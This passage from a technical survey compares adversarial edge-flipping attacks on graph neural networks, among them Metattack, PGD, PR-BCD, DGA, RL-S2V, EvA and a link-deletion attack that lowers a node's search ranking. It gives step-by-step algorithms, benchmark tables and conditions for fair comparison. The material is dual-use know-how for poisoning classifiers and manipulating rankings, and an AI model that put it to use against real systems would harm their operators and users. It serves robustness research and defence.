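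The guarantee comes with a change in what the method estimates. Retraining a GCN from new random weights can produce different final weights for reasons unrelated to the edge. The method therefore estimates how the current weights would shift in response to the edit if the weights and the model's outputs had to stay close to their present values. This is closer to a brief round of further training than to retraining from scratch.

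On Cora, with a four-layer GCN, the new method's estimated changes in validation loss had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual changes, for additions and removals together. The older influence function reached 0.49. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the actual changes were measured by training further from the original weights for the new method and by complete retraining for the older one. A poisoning victim trains from scratch, so the new method's test was easier than the task an attacker faces. In the same experiment, the parameter-shift and message-propagation terms were of similar size but almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.07, so an estimate that leaves out message propagation loses a good deal of information.

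Like the earlier method, this one is designed for single edits, and the paper lists the joint effect of several edits as a weakness. The correlation was still 0.84 when the team added 100 edges at once.

### Results against DICE and PR-BCD

The team then used the estimates in an attack that can both add and remove edges, and compared it with DICE and PR-BCD, a gradient attack that searches a random block of node pairs at a time. In this test the attacker knows the model. The influence-based attack samples 10,000 candidate edits, about 0.3% of the node pairs on Cora and 0.005% on Pubmed, and picks those that should raise the validation loss most. The table gives a GCN's accuracy and its spread over ten runs after each attack changes 5% of the edges.

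| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 ± 0.3% | 69.3 ± 0.5% | 75.6 ± 1.0% |
| DICE | 80.0 ± 0.5% | 68.1 ± 0.5% | 73.5 ± 1.1% |
| PR-BCD | 78.7 ± 0.9% | 66.4 ± 0.5% | 70.9 ± 1.7% |
| Older influence function | 80.6 ± 0.4% | 69.3 ± 0.5% | 75.2 ± 0.9% |
| New influence function | 78.4 ± 0.8% | 65.1 ± 0.9% | 69.9 ± 1.1% |

The new attack did the most damage on all three graphs, and also at budgets of 1% and 3%. Its 1.3-point lead over PR-BCD on Citeseer is solid, but its leads on Cora and Pubmed are smaller than the spread. But at 5%, it did less damage than DICE on every graph when it ranked edges by how they affect the flow of information between distant nodes, or by how alike they make neighbouring nodes. The paper doesn't include Metattack in this comparison, and the accuracies combine additions and removals, so they don't show which kind of edit caused the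 damage.

The older influence function had almost no effect in this test, although the same idea produced the strongest attack in the removal-only comparison. Both experiments attack a GCN on the public splits of the same three graphs, so their losses at 5% are comparable.

| Points of accuracy lost at 5% | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, removals only | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| DICE, additions and removals | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
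| Influence function on SGC, removals only | 8.3 | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| Older influence function in the 2025 test | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| New influence function, additions and removals | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.7 |

The two DICE rows fit the expectation that forbidding additions weakens the attack, at least on Citeseer and Pubmed. The other rows are harder to reconcile with it. Part of the difference may come from the model on which the attacker computes the scores. The older function is accurate for SGC but unreliable for a GCN, so computing the scores on a simple surrogate and transferring the result could work better than computing them on the victim itself, in which case knowing the victim model would not always be an advantage.

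But it doesn't explain why the new attack, which has access to the model and can add edges, does so much less damage than the removal-only attack from 2022. One possible reason is its small sample of candidates. On Cora, a random sample of 10,000 node pairs would contain only about 15 existing edges, so the attack could miss nearly all the best removals unless it scores existing edges separately. The 2022 losses may also depend on details of the training or the budget that the paper doesn't report. Chen and colleagues published their code, so others could check this by rerunning the comparison with several random seeds and random deletion as a baseline.

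## Other ways to search for harmful edges

Metattack needs a lot of computation because it computes a gradient for every pair of nodes and retrains its surrogate after every flip. Other attacks avoid one or both of these steps. PGD and PR-BCD treat flips as fractions and adjust them gradually, DGA trains its surrogate only once, and RL-S2V and EvA work without gradients. Most of these attacks are evasion attacks on a model with fixed weights, so their results aren't directly comparable with Metattack's poisoning results.

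### Fractional flips: PGD and min-max

Metattack makes one whole flip at a time. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, instead let every flip take a value between 0 and 1 during the search and turn the values into whole flips only at the end. If $s_{ij}$ is the flip value of a pair, the altered graph is

$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij} + (1 - 2A_{ij})\,s_{ij}.$$

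At $s_{ij} = 0.3$, an existing edge keeps a weight of 0.7 and a missing edge gets a weight of 0.3.

The attacker knows the model and its weights, and may add and remove edges. The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which alternates between following a gradient and returning to the permitted region:

1. Compute the gradient of the attack loss $f$ for every flip value, and move all the values a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
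2. Project the values back onto the budget. If they add up to more than $\Delta$, subtract the same number $\mu$ from all of them and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. Choose $\mu$ so that the results add up to exactly $\Delta$.
3. Repeat, for example 200 times.
4. Treat the final values as probabilities, draw 20 random sets of flips and keep the most damaging set that stays within the budget.

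Suppose the budget is one flip and four node pairs have the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 after a gradient step. The projection subtracts $\mu = 0.4$ from each value and sets negative results to 0, which gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. These add up to 1, the budget. A random draw from these probabilities contains at most one flip 75% of the time, so 20 draws nearly always produce a valid attack. Because the pairs share one budget, a pair with a high value early on can lose it later, whereas a greedy attack rarely undoes a flip.

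The min-max version is for a model that retrains on the altered graph. It solves

$$\min_{s}\,\max_{W}\; f(s, W)$$

by taking turns. The program improves the weights $W$ for 20 steps on the current graph, takes one PGD step on the flip values, and starts again. This costs less than Metattack's complete retraining, but it is a rougher picture of poisoning. Here the model and the attacker pull the same loss in opposite directions, whereas a real victim trains from scratch and minimises its error on the labelled nodes only.

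The table gives a GCN's error rate after each attack changes 5% of the edges, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack. Dashes mark combinations that Xu and colleagues did not test.

| Attack | Cora, fixed weights | Cora, retrained | Citeseer, fixed weights | Citeseer, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | – | 28.9% | – |
| DICE | 18.9% | – | 29.8% | – |
| Metattack without retraining | 25.2% | – | 34.6% | – |
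| Metattack (Meta-Self) | 22.7% | 29.6% | 31.2% | 39.7% |
| PGD | 28.0% | – | 36.0% | – |
| Min-max | 26.4% | 30.8% | 34.1% | 37.5% |

PGD does the most damage to a model with fixed weights. Metattack does less damage in that setting than even its own variant without retraining, because it picks flips that disrupt training. Once the model retrains, min-max does slightly more damage than Metattack on Cora and less on Citeseer. Xu and colleagues warn that the retrained weights come from their own alternating procedure and may be poor for reasons other than the attack. Hussain and colleagues found that min-max did less damage than DICE on Cora-ML, which is another reason to doubt that min-max is a strong poisoning attack.

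### A random block of pairs: PR-BCD

PGD still stores a value for every pair of nodes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, put the memory for such an attack at around 20 GB on Pubmed and about 1 TB on arXiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers. Their alternative is projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a block of $b$ pairs at a time:

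1. Draw $b$ random pairs and give each a flip value close to zero.
2. Compute gradients for these pairs only, take a step, and project onto the budget as in PGD.
3. Keep the pairs whose values are still positive and replace the rest with new random pairs. If more than half of the block is positive, drop the lowest values so that half of the block is new.
4. After 400 rounds, stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the remaining values for another 100.
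5. Draw sets of flips, as in PGD, and keep the most damaging one.

The attacker knows the graph, the model and all the labels, and may add and remove edges. The extra memory grows with $b$ instead of with the square of the number of nodes.

| Graph | Pairs in the block | Graphics memory | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 1,000,000 | 0.34 GB | 0.12 s |
| Pubmed | 2,500,000 | 0.89 GB | 0.32 s |
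| arXiv | 10,000,000 | 4.29 GB | 1.55 s |

At these speeds, 500 rounds would take under three minutes on Pubmed and 13 minutes on arXiv. Hussain and colleagues' run of ordinary PGD took 26 hours on Pubmed, though on a different setup. These timings are only a rough guide, because Geisler and colleagues also report less than two minutes for training and attack together on arXiv.

The smaller search does little to weaken the attack. With 5% of the edges changed on Cora-ML, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 71.3%, PGD lowered it to 72.6%, and DICE, which here used 60% of its budget to add edges, lowered it to 81.7%. GR-BCD, a greedy variant that flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each block, lowered it to 69.7%.

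PR-BCD also works when it searches only a tiny part of the possible node pairs. On Pubmed, each round brings in at least 1.25 million new pairs, so 400 rounds probably cover more than 90% of all pairs. On Products, a graph of 2.4 million items for sale, the same number of rounds covers less than 0.2%. Changing about 2% of the edges in Products still pushed accuracy below 60%, the level of a network that does not use the edges. Large graphs seem to contain so many harmful additions that a small random sample includes enough of them.

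A random block contains many possible additions but few possible removals. A Pubmed block of 2.5 million node pairs includes only about 570 of the graph's 44,338 edges.

### Why the loss matters for PGD

Geisler and colleagues found that the choice of attack loss made more difference than searching a block of node pairs instead of all pairs. Cross-entropy uses much of the budget on nodes the model already misclassifies, as Liu and colleagues later found for Metattack. One of Xu and colleagues' losses avoids this by giving no further reward once a node is misclassified. In PGD, however, the node's gradient then drops to zero, so its flips stop gaining value while the projection keeps subtracting $\mu$ from them. After a few rounds the flips are too weak to keep the node misclassified, and the cycle repeats.

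The replacement is the tanh margin,

$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c \ne c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}\Big),$$

where $z_c$ is the model's raw score for class $c$ and $c^*$ is the true class. The attacker tries to raise this number. It changes fastest for nodes near the boundary between right and wrong, and it levels off for nodes that are far on either side. With a 5% budget on Cora-ML, PGD left the GCN at 76.7% with cross-entropy, 78.4% with the loss that stops at misclassification, and 72.6% with the tanh margin. A weak PGD result in another paper may therefore reflect its loss and not its search.

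Geisler and colleagues ran their attack, PR-BCD, with the model's weights fixed, but others have extended it. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) uses PR-BCD for poisoning, following an earlier method that used PGD. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) applies PR-BCD to a defended model on the arXiv graph, with a block of one million node pairs, and suggests simulating only a few training steps when poisoning larger graphs.

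### Training once and sampling the flips: DGA

Differentiable Graph Attack (DGA), the method from *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, tackles Metattack's other expense, the retraining. It is a gray-box poisoning attack with a GCN as the surrogate, and it may add and remove edges. The attacker trains the surrogate once on the clean graph, giving weights $\theta$. A matrix $Q$ holds a score for every pair of nodes, which starts high for existing edges and very low for missing ones. The attack then works as follows:

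1. Add random noise to the scores and link each node to its $k$ highest-scoring partners. This gives a sparse graph to work with.
2. Take one training step on this graph from the surrogate's original weights, $\hat\theta = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}$, as a stand-in for complete retraining.
3. Compute the gradient of the attack loss at $\hat\theta$, update $Q$, and return to step 1.
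4. After the last round, convert $Q$ into edge probabilities $P$ and give each pair the score $(P_{ij} - A_{ij})(1 - 2A_{ij})$, which is high where the learned probability differs most from the real graph in the direction of a flip.
5. Draw $\Delta$ pairs at random, favouring high scores, and flip them. Repeat the draw several times and keep the set with the best attack loss.

Steps 1 to 4 don't depend on the budget, so an attacker who wants 1%, 3% and 5% versions of the attack runs them once and draws three times. In contrast, Metattack's running time grows with every flip.

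The attack's first-order variant ignores how the edges affect the training step, and its other variant estimates this effect from two extra gradients. The table compares both with Metattack on Citeseer, where the GCN's clean accuracy was 71.81%. Its time and memory figures are for a 5% budget.

| Attack | Time | Graphics memory | Accuracy at 1% | Accuracy at 3% | Accuracy at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
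| Metattack (Meta-Self) | 114 s | 17.6 GB | 71.48% | 69.30% | 66.91% |
| DGA, first-order | 14 s | 1.3 GB | 68.75% | 67.89% | 66.91% |
| DGA, with training effect | 17 s | 1.4 GB | 68.51% | 68.15% | 67.45% |

On Citeseer, first-order DGA is eight times as fast as Metattack, needs a thirteenth of the memory, and does at least as much damage. At a 5% perturbation rate, Metattack lowered accuracy to 75.46% on Cora and 76.40% on Polblogs, while first-order DGA lowered it only to 78.07% and 87.01%. DICE lowered accuracy on Polblogs slightly more than DGA did, to 86.85%. The paper describes DGA as nearly equivalent to the best earlier attacks, which is true on Citeseer but not on Polblogs.

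The memory saving also depends on how Metattack is implemented. The DGA paper reports 22 GB for Metattack on Cora, but Yoon and colleagues measured 5.5 GB on the same 2,485-node version. DGA used 1.6 GB, less than either figure, but it still stores a score for every pair of nodes, so its memory use also grows with the square of the number of nodes. The DGA paper leaves large graphs to future work.

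The first-order variant works, which is surprising because Metattack's first-order approximation did less damage than DICE. One difference is that DGA collects gradients from many randomly drawn graphs before flipping any edges. This may explain why it works, but the paper doesn't test that.

### Learning to delete edges from predictions: RL-S2V

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, consider an attacker who can only submit a graph and read off the predicted class. Without gradients, the attacker can still learn by trial and error. Their attack, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns which ones lead to a reward. It is an evasion attack on one target node at a time:

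1. The agent starts with the clean graph and a target node.
2. It chooses one end of an edge, then the other, and flips that edge.
3. After $m$ flips, it receives a reward of +1 if the model now misclassifies the target and −1 if not.

Choosing the two ends separately saves a great deal of work. On Pubmed, the agent compares 19,717 nodes twice instead of comparing every pair at once. Two functions, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, estimate the final reward of each choice, and they fit together through

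$$Q_1(\text{graph}, u) = \max_v\, Q_2(\text{graph}, u, v).$$

The value of choosing node $u$ is thus the value of the best edge the agent could complete from there. Both functions are small graph neural networks of a type called structure2vec, the "S2V" in the name. The agent learns one policy for all targets, so it can attack nodes it wasn't trained on. Once trained, it proposes an attack in time proportional to the number of nodes plus edges.

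The method can add and delete edges, but in the node classification experiments Dai and colleagues allowed only one deletion, within two steps of the target, to keep the changes small. This is one of the few removal-only tests in which the best possible attack is known, because a program can try every permitted deletion. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on 1,000 test nodes.

| Attack | Feedback from the model | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
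|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| Random deletion | None | 67.6% | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| Largest gradient | Everything | 63.0% | 71.3% | 72.4% |
| Genetic algorithm | Class probabilities | 63.7% | 71.2% | 72.3% |
| RL-S2V | Predicted class | 62.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| Every deletion tried | Predicted class | 62.5% | 70.7% | 71.8% |

All three guided searches come within 1.2 points of the optimum. For a single removal, the choice of search method hardly matters, and access to the model's gradients gives no advantage over access to its predictions. Trying every nearby edge also takes little compute and uses the same feedback as RL-S2V.

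The learned agent is more useful when the attacker can't query the model about the nodes they want to attack. Dai and colleagues trained it on one set of nodes and applied it to 500 others without further queries. On Cora, the agent lowered accuracy on these nodes from 80.2% to 75.0%. Random deletion lowered it to 78.4% and the best possible deletion to 70.8%, so the agent achieved a little over half of the largest possible drop.

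These losses of eight to ten points are similar to what Metattack achieves with a 5% budget, but they are much easier to cause because each target gets its own deletion from a fresh copy of the clean graph, so the 1,000 attacks don't share a budget. Dai and colleagues note that a second deletion would lower accuracy to 60% or less, but they didn't allow it because losing two links could change what a sparsely connected node really is.

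The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) describes ReWatt, a later reinforcement-learning attack that did more damage than RL-S2V, and attributes this partly to a better balance between adding and removing edges.

### Evolving whole sets of flips: EvA

Gradients rate each flip separately, although flips can strengthen or cancel each other. The attack in *EvA*, a paper at the ICLR conference in 2026, therefore evaluates complete sets of flips and improves them with a genetic algorithm:

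1. Create a population of random candidates. Each candidate is a list of $\delta$ node pairs to flip, where $\delta$ is the budget.
2. Apply each list to the graph, run the model and record its accuracy.
3. Keep the lists that lower accuracy most. Produce new lists by joining part of one good list to part of another.
4. Replace some pairs in the new lists at random. Each replacement must touch a node that is under attack and that the model still classifies correctly.
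5. Return to step 2 until time runs out.

The attacker may add and remove edges and needs no access to the model beyond its predictions, which the paper calls black-box access. To measure accuracy, the attacker must also know or guess the labels of the nodes under attack. The memory for the candidates grows with the budget, not with the number of possible pairs. A population of 1,000 lists with 400 flips each contains 400,000 numbers, or about 3 MB. Step 2 takes the most computation because it needs one prediction run per candidate in every generation. The team evaluates many candidates at once by packing their graphs into one large graph, but an attacker who queries someone else's service would be unlikely to send that many requests unnoticed.

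*EvA* reports an additional accuracy drop of about 11% on average over the best earlier attack. Its advantage over PR-BCD, the main competing attack, varies a good deal. On a graph of computer products sold on Amazon, EvA lowered a GCN's accuracy to 72.94% with a 1% budget, compared with 77.28% for PR-BCD. With a 10% budget, the accuracies were 60.13% and 61.99%, and EvA's results varied by 3.7 points between data splits.

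Dai and colleagues' genetic algorithm was no better than a gradient attack, so evolving candidates can't by itself explain EvA's gain. The EvA paper tests its changes to that algorithm one at a time on Cora-ML, and the table gives the GCN's accuracy after the attack.

| What the algorithm optimises | Replacement of pairs | 2% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Anywhere | 80.28% | 78.86% | 76.86% |
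| Cross-entropy | At nodes still classified correctly | 76.65% | 72.52% | 68.75% |
| Accuracy | Anywhere | 69.39% | 54.02% | 48.32% |
| Accuracy | At nodes still classified correctly | 68.96% | 52.95% | 41.99% |

Most of the improvement comes from optimising accuracy directly, because this avoids the waste that comes with cross-entropy. A gradient attack can't do this, because a small change to an edge weight usually doesn't change accuracy.

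The loss doesn't fully explain EvA's lead over PR-BCD, which uses the tanh margin, because EvA is almost as strong with a margin loss as with accuracy. The team hypothesizes that PR-BCD gets stuck in local optima, sets of flips that no small adjustment improves, while random replacement and recombination let EvA escape. Two experiments support this. On Pubmed, PR-BCD gained little from more rounds or from blocks of up to four million pairs, whereas EvA kept improving with a larger population. In attacks on single nodes, PR-BCD was better with one flip and EvA with two or more, as one would expect if the interaction between flips causes the difference. On Cora-ML, 16 targets withstood up to ten flips from PR-BCD, but only two withstood EvA.

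Part of EvA's lead on large graphs comes from splitting the nodes under attack into groups and attacking one group after another, which lowered accuracy on arXiv from 65.18% to 51.60% at a 5% budget. The same method considerably improved PR-BCD, though EvA stayed ahead.

*EvA* also calculates its budget percentages differently from most other papers. It counts only edges that touch the nodes under attack, which are 10% of the graph, so a 5% budget on Pubmed is roughly 420 flips instead of 2,216. The model also trains without the test nodes. Because of both differences, an accuracy of 53% at a 5% budget can't be compared with Metattack's figures for the same percentage.

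### What a removal-only rule does to the cost

The attacks differ most in what they store and in what they must repeat.

| Attack | What the search stores | What it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Metattack | A gradient for every pair, plus the training history | Complete retraining for each flip |
| PGD | A value for every pair | One gradient per round |
| PR-BCD | A value for every pair in the block | One gradient per round, for the block only |
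| DGA | A score for every pair | One training step and one gradient per round |
| RL-S2V | The agent's weights | One run of the agent per target, after training |
| EvA | A list of flips for each candidate | One prediction per candidate and generation |

These search methods differ largely because there are so many possible edges to add. As on Cora, an attacker who can only remove edges needs gradients only for the existing edges. On Pubmed, that cuts the candidates from about 194 million node pairs to 44,338 edges, and the gradient from 1.6 GB to 177 KB.

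PR-BCD then no longer needs to sample, because a block of 44,338 pairs holds every candidate, and the attack becomes PGD on the list of edges. DGA would need to score only the existing edges, and EvA would draw its lists from the same edges.

Metattack, which ran out of memory on Pubmed in the removal-only comparison, would gain the most from computing gradients only for existing edges. It would still have to store the training history, but because Pubmed has three classes, the linear surrogate's intermediate results take less than 1 MB per step. By a rough estimate, 100 steps would need a few hundred megabytes. The running time also looks manageable. Chen and colleagues retrained SGC 44,338 times in 900 seconds, and at that speed the 2,216 retrainings for a 5% budget would take 45 seconds. Working backwards through the training would multiply this time, but probably to no more than a few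 hours.

Even with the rule, the problem is hard to solve exactly because removals still interact. Dai and colleagues' results show that simple searches are nearly optimal for one removal, and EvA's results suggest that they fall short when the effect of one flip depends on others. Running EvA with removals only, on the same budgets as Metattack and the influence-based attack, would show how much damage those two attacks miss.

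## Fair comparison beyond the type of edit

If attacks may only remove edges, differences in damage can't come from the kind of edit, but they can still come from the labels an attack uses, the victim model's settings or the choice of target nodes. Three comparisons show how much these conditions matter. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction* (Wu, Chow and colleagues, 2024) compares DICE, GraphPoison, Metattack and four other untargeted attacks, all allowed to add and remove edges. Ngo and colleagues tested targeted attacks on carefully tuned victim models. *Graph Poisoning for Node Rank Manipulation* (Hosseini, Hamidi Rad and colleagues, submitted to a 2026 web conference) describes an attack that deletes links to push a chosen node down a ranking.

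### Where GraphPoison ranks when attacks may add edges

Wu and colleagues (not the team behind SGC) call GraphPoison "NEA" and cite Bojchevski and Günnemann's 2019 paper for it. They used the DeepRobust implementation, which can remove edges, add edges, or use the add-by-remove strategy. The attacker trains a GCN as the surrogate. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN trained on the altered graph, averaged over five random seeds. CS is a graph of 18,333 nodes in 15 classes, and STRG-Heuristic is another rule-based attack. Dashes mark runs that exceeded the available memory.

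| Attack | Cora, 5% | Cora, 10% | Pubmed, 5% | Pubmed, 10% | CS, 5% | CS, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.1% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| GraphPoison | 82.5% | 81.3% | 85.5% | 84.3% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| DICE | 82.0% | 80.6% | 85.2% | 83.4% | 91.8% | 91.2% |
| STRG-Heuristic | 79.1% | 77.2% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 91.1% |
| PR-BCD | 81.1% | 79.7% | 83.4% | 81.5% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
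| PGD | 78.2% | 74.8% | 81.3% | 78.1% | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| GraD | 76.3% | 72.5% | 77.7% | 65.9% | – | – |
| Metattack | 74.5% | 71.2% | 78.1% | 62.8% | 82.3% | 77.0% |

GraphPoison did the least damage on all three graphs at both budgets, except at 2%, where DICE was weaker on Cora and the two tied on CS. The gap between them was never more than 0.9 points, so it is safer to conclude only that both are weak. They also did about the same damage in the removal-only comparison.

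The two experiments tested GraphPoison in different modes. Wu and colleagues counted each attack's flips in a test whose accuracies match those for Pubmed, and all of GraphPoison's flips were additions. Chen and colleagues allowed it only removals. GraphPoison is therefore weak against a GCN in both modes, though its last place here may still be partly due to the mode. In Gupta and Chakraborty's tests on Cora, its additions did less damage than random ones.

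In the same count, attacks that were allowed the same types of edit used them in different proportions. DICE made 49.8% of its flips by removing edges, and PGD made 3.3%. Metattack, GraD, PR-BCD and STRG-Heuristic only added edges, although Metattack had used about a fifth of its flips for removals on Cora-ML. The table therefore mostly compares added edges, and only DICE used about half its budget on removals.

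The ranking of the attacks also depends on the victim model. On Pubmed with a 5% budget, Metattack lowered the GCN's accuracy by 8.1 points and PGD lowered it by 4.8. PGD did more damage to GAT, leaving accuracy at 80.7%, compared with 83.0% after Metattack. Against GNNGuard, a defence that gives little or no weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, Metattack did no damage on Pubmed and PGD lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Chen and colleagues' removal-only comparison uses only a GCN as the victim, so its ranking may not hold for other models.

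### Deleting links to lower a node's rank

Search systems that rank items often use the links between them, so deleting a few links can push an item down the list. In Hosseini and colleagues' attack, the attacker can't see inside the ranking model but can observe the scores it gives. Let $J(G; v)$ be the average score of the target node $v$ over the searches that should find it. The attack works as follows:

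1. Delete each of the target's links in turn and record the drop in its score, $\max\big(0,\; J(G; v) - J(G \setminus e; v)\big)$. A deletion that raises the score counts as zero.
2. Draw several random samples of the nodes around the target, and train a small model to predict each link's drop from its surroundings in the sample.
3. Average the predictions over the samples and delete the links with the highest averages, up to the budget.

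The team compared this method with several others on three graphs, using two ranking models, EPAGCL and GCA. The table gives the average number of places a target fell after five deletions. A negative number means it rose. The degree rule deletes links to low-degree nodes near the target.

| Method | Pubmed, EPAGCL | Pubmed, GCA | Amazon-Photo, EPAGCL | Amazon-Photo, GCA | CoraFull, EPAGCL | CoraFull, GCA |
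|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 13.7 | −14.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Nettack | 14.1 | −30.1 | 2.9 | −0.5 | 2.6 | 18.0 |
| Degree rule | 27.6 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 10.9 | 13.2 |
| New attack | 76.8 | 81.1 | 15.3 | 12.8 | 17.0 | 28.3 |

Nettack did worse than the degree rule at every budget from one to five in five of the six settings. In three of them, it also did worse than random deletion after five deletions. The degree rule's success fits with degree normalisation in a GCN, which gives more weight to neighbours with few links.

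Hosseini and colleagues blame Nettack's linear surrogate, which they think misses the interactions in modern graph neural networks. But Nettack was also designed for a different task from the one they test. It selects edits that change a node's class, and these needn't lower the node's score in a search. It also mainly adds edges.

The methods may not all have been limited to deleting edges. Hosseini and colleagues write that every method had the same budget and evaluation protocol, but they don't say how they kept Nettack from adding edges. They also describe another competitor, NAG-R, as rewiring edges while preserving node degrees, which normally requires adding edges.

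The methods also used different information. The new attack measures how each deletion changes the target's score, while the degree rule and Nettack don't use these scores. A simple baseline would use the same measurements to delete the links whose removal lowers the score most, without training a model. With a budget of one, no other deletion at the target could lower its score more. The results don't include this baseline, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the trained model and how much from access to the scores.

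Finally, the same budget is larger relative to a node's number of links on a sparser graph. The average Pubmed node has about 4.5 links, so five deletions can cut off a typical target completely. The average node in Amazon-Photo, a graph of products, has about 31. This probably explains part of why the fall with EPAGCL is about 77 places on Pubmed but 15 on Amazon-Photo.

### Targets, tuning and labelled nodes

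Attackers who choose their own test cases can make an attack look stronger than it is. Many papers on targeted attacks follow the Nettack paper and test on 40 nodes: the ten that the model classifies most confidently, the ten that it classifies correctly by the smallest margin, and 20 random ones. Most nodes in a citation graph have few links, so this selection contains few well-connected nodes.

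Ngo and colleagues instead used 50 correctly classified targets: the ten with the highest degrees, the ten with the lowest, the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and ten random nodes. Including degree in the selection lowered the attacks' success by 9.8% on average, with drops of about 7% on Cora, 7.5% on Citeseer and 15% on Pubmed. Success fell because high-degree nodes are harder to attack. In a separate breakdown by degree, the average misclassification rate under the three strongest evasion attacks on Cora was 88% for nodes with one link, 65% for nodes with four and 6% for nodes with 14.

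The victim model's settings also affect the results. Ngo and colleagues tried 2,187 combinations of layer count, learning rate and other settings for the GCN alone. For each of five data splits, they kept the combination that did best on clean validation data, and they tuned the surrogates in the same way. Skipping the tuning changed the attacks' success by 5.2% on average and by up to 19%. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but on Pubmed a tuned GraphSAGE was harder to attack than one with fixed settings. An evaluation with untuned victims can therefore overstate or understate an attack's success, and the error may differ between attacks.

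The best-performing attack also changed with the type of graph. The benchmark covers six published attacks and one simple baseline, all aimed at single nodes, so it doesn't include DICE, Metattack or GraphPoison.

- **Homophilic graphs:** Nettack was the strongest attack overall. Against undefended models it had an average rank of 1.65 out of seven in the poisoning tests, ahead of FGA, an attack that follows the gradient of a GCN, at 3.23.
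- **Heterophilic graphs:** FGA came first with an average rank of 1.92, and Nettack fell to 5.48.
- **arXiv:** SGA, which searches only a small region around the target, did the most damage. With one flip by evasion, it made a GCN misclassify 36.7% of the targets, compared with 23.3% for PR-BCD.

PR-BCD did best when the victim resembled its surrogate, a GCN. It beat Nettack in 10 of 15 evasion tests against GCNs on homophilic graphs. Against other types of model, it fell behind FGA. An attack's rank can therefore shift by several places depending on which victims the experimenters include.

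The simple baseline, L¹D-RND, shows that some attacks gain little from their complexity. For each flip, it decides at random whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, it randomly samples nodes that aren't neighbours of the target and links the target to the one with the highest degree. To remove one, it samples some of the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one with the largest feature values in its surroundings.

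This baseline was the weakest of the seven against undefended models on homophilic graphs, as one would expect of an attack that links its targets to high-degree nodes. But against defended models on the same graphs, it did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion tests and 18 of 45 poisoning tests. Ngo and colleagues suggest that many defences are built around the patterns that optimised attacks leave, so they miss simpler edits. The team also tested one version of the baseline that only adds edges and one that only removes them. Both usually beat random edits, and the adding version was stronger in many settings.

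Studies also differ in the number of labelled nodes, which is easier to overlook. Ngo and colleagues label 10% of the nodes for training, or about 1,970 papers on Pubmed, whereas the standard split labels 60. On Pubmed, Wu and colleagues' clean GCN reached 86.2% accuracy, the same as Zügner and Günnemann reported, while Chen and colleagues' removal-only comparison started at 79.8%. Wu and colleagues therefore probably used far more labels than Chen and colleagues did. This could help explain why, with a 5% budget on Pubmed, Metattack did only about half as much damage with additions as the influence-based attack did with removals alone.

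### Seven conditions to hold equal

These cases suggest that a comparison of attacks should hold seven conditions equal. A difference in any of them could change the ranking even if every attack made only one kind of edit.

| Condition | Wu and colleagues | Ngo and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted flips | Add and remove | Add and remove | Remove only, but unclear for Nettack and NAG-R |
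| Budget | Same share of edges | Same number of flips per target | Same number of flips per target |
| Labels and feedback | Differ between attacks | Same training labels available | Differ between attacks |
| Data split | Not described | Five splits, the same for all models | Not described |
| Victim tuning | Not described | Full search for each split | Not described |
| Targets | Whole test set | 50 nodes in five groups | Choice not described |
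| Compute limit | Limited by graphics memory | 120 hours | Four days |

Ngo and colleagues control the most conditions, but their benchmark can't be used to tell whether adding or removing edges does more damage, because all the published attacks could both add and remove edges. Hosseini and colleagues come closest to a removal-only test, but they don't fix most of the other conditions. Of the three groups, only Wu and colleagues include DICE, GraphPoison and Metattack.

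Giving every attack the same labels would mean changing some of the attacks. Wu and colleagues' threat model lets the attacker see all labels, but DICE, GraphPoison and Metattack don't use them equally. DICE could use predicted labels instead of true ones, as one published variant already does.

Even with the same percentage budget, two papers may allow different numbers of flips. Wu and colleagues list Cora with 10,556 edges, which counts each link twice. If they took 5% of that figure, each attack had about 528 flips. If they counted each link once, it had about 264. The larger budget wouldn't affect the ranking within their paper, but it would make their accuracies look lower than those from a paper that took the same percentage of links counted once.

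Compute limits affect which attacks appear in a ranking, so a missing result doesn't mean that an attack is weak. On the arXiv dataset, only SGA, PR-BCD and L¹D-RND finished within Ngo and colleagues' 120-hour limit. NAG-R did not finish within Hosseini and colleagues' limit on CoraFull with either ranking model. GraD ran out of memory on CS, as Metattack did on Pubmed in the removal-only comparison.

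### What a defence can see

A defender usually has only the altered graph. Added edges are in that graph, so a program can examine them one by one, but the defender would have to look for deleted edges among all the unconnected pairs of nodes. If an attacker makes 271 flips on Cora, a 5% budget, and all of them are additions, about one edge in 21 is false. If all of them are removals, about one in 13,500 of the 3.66 million unconnected pairs is a deleted edge.

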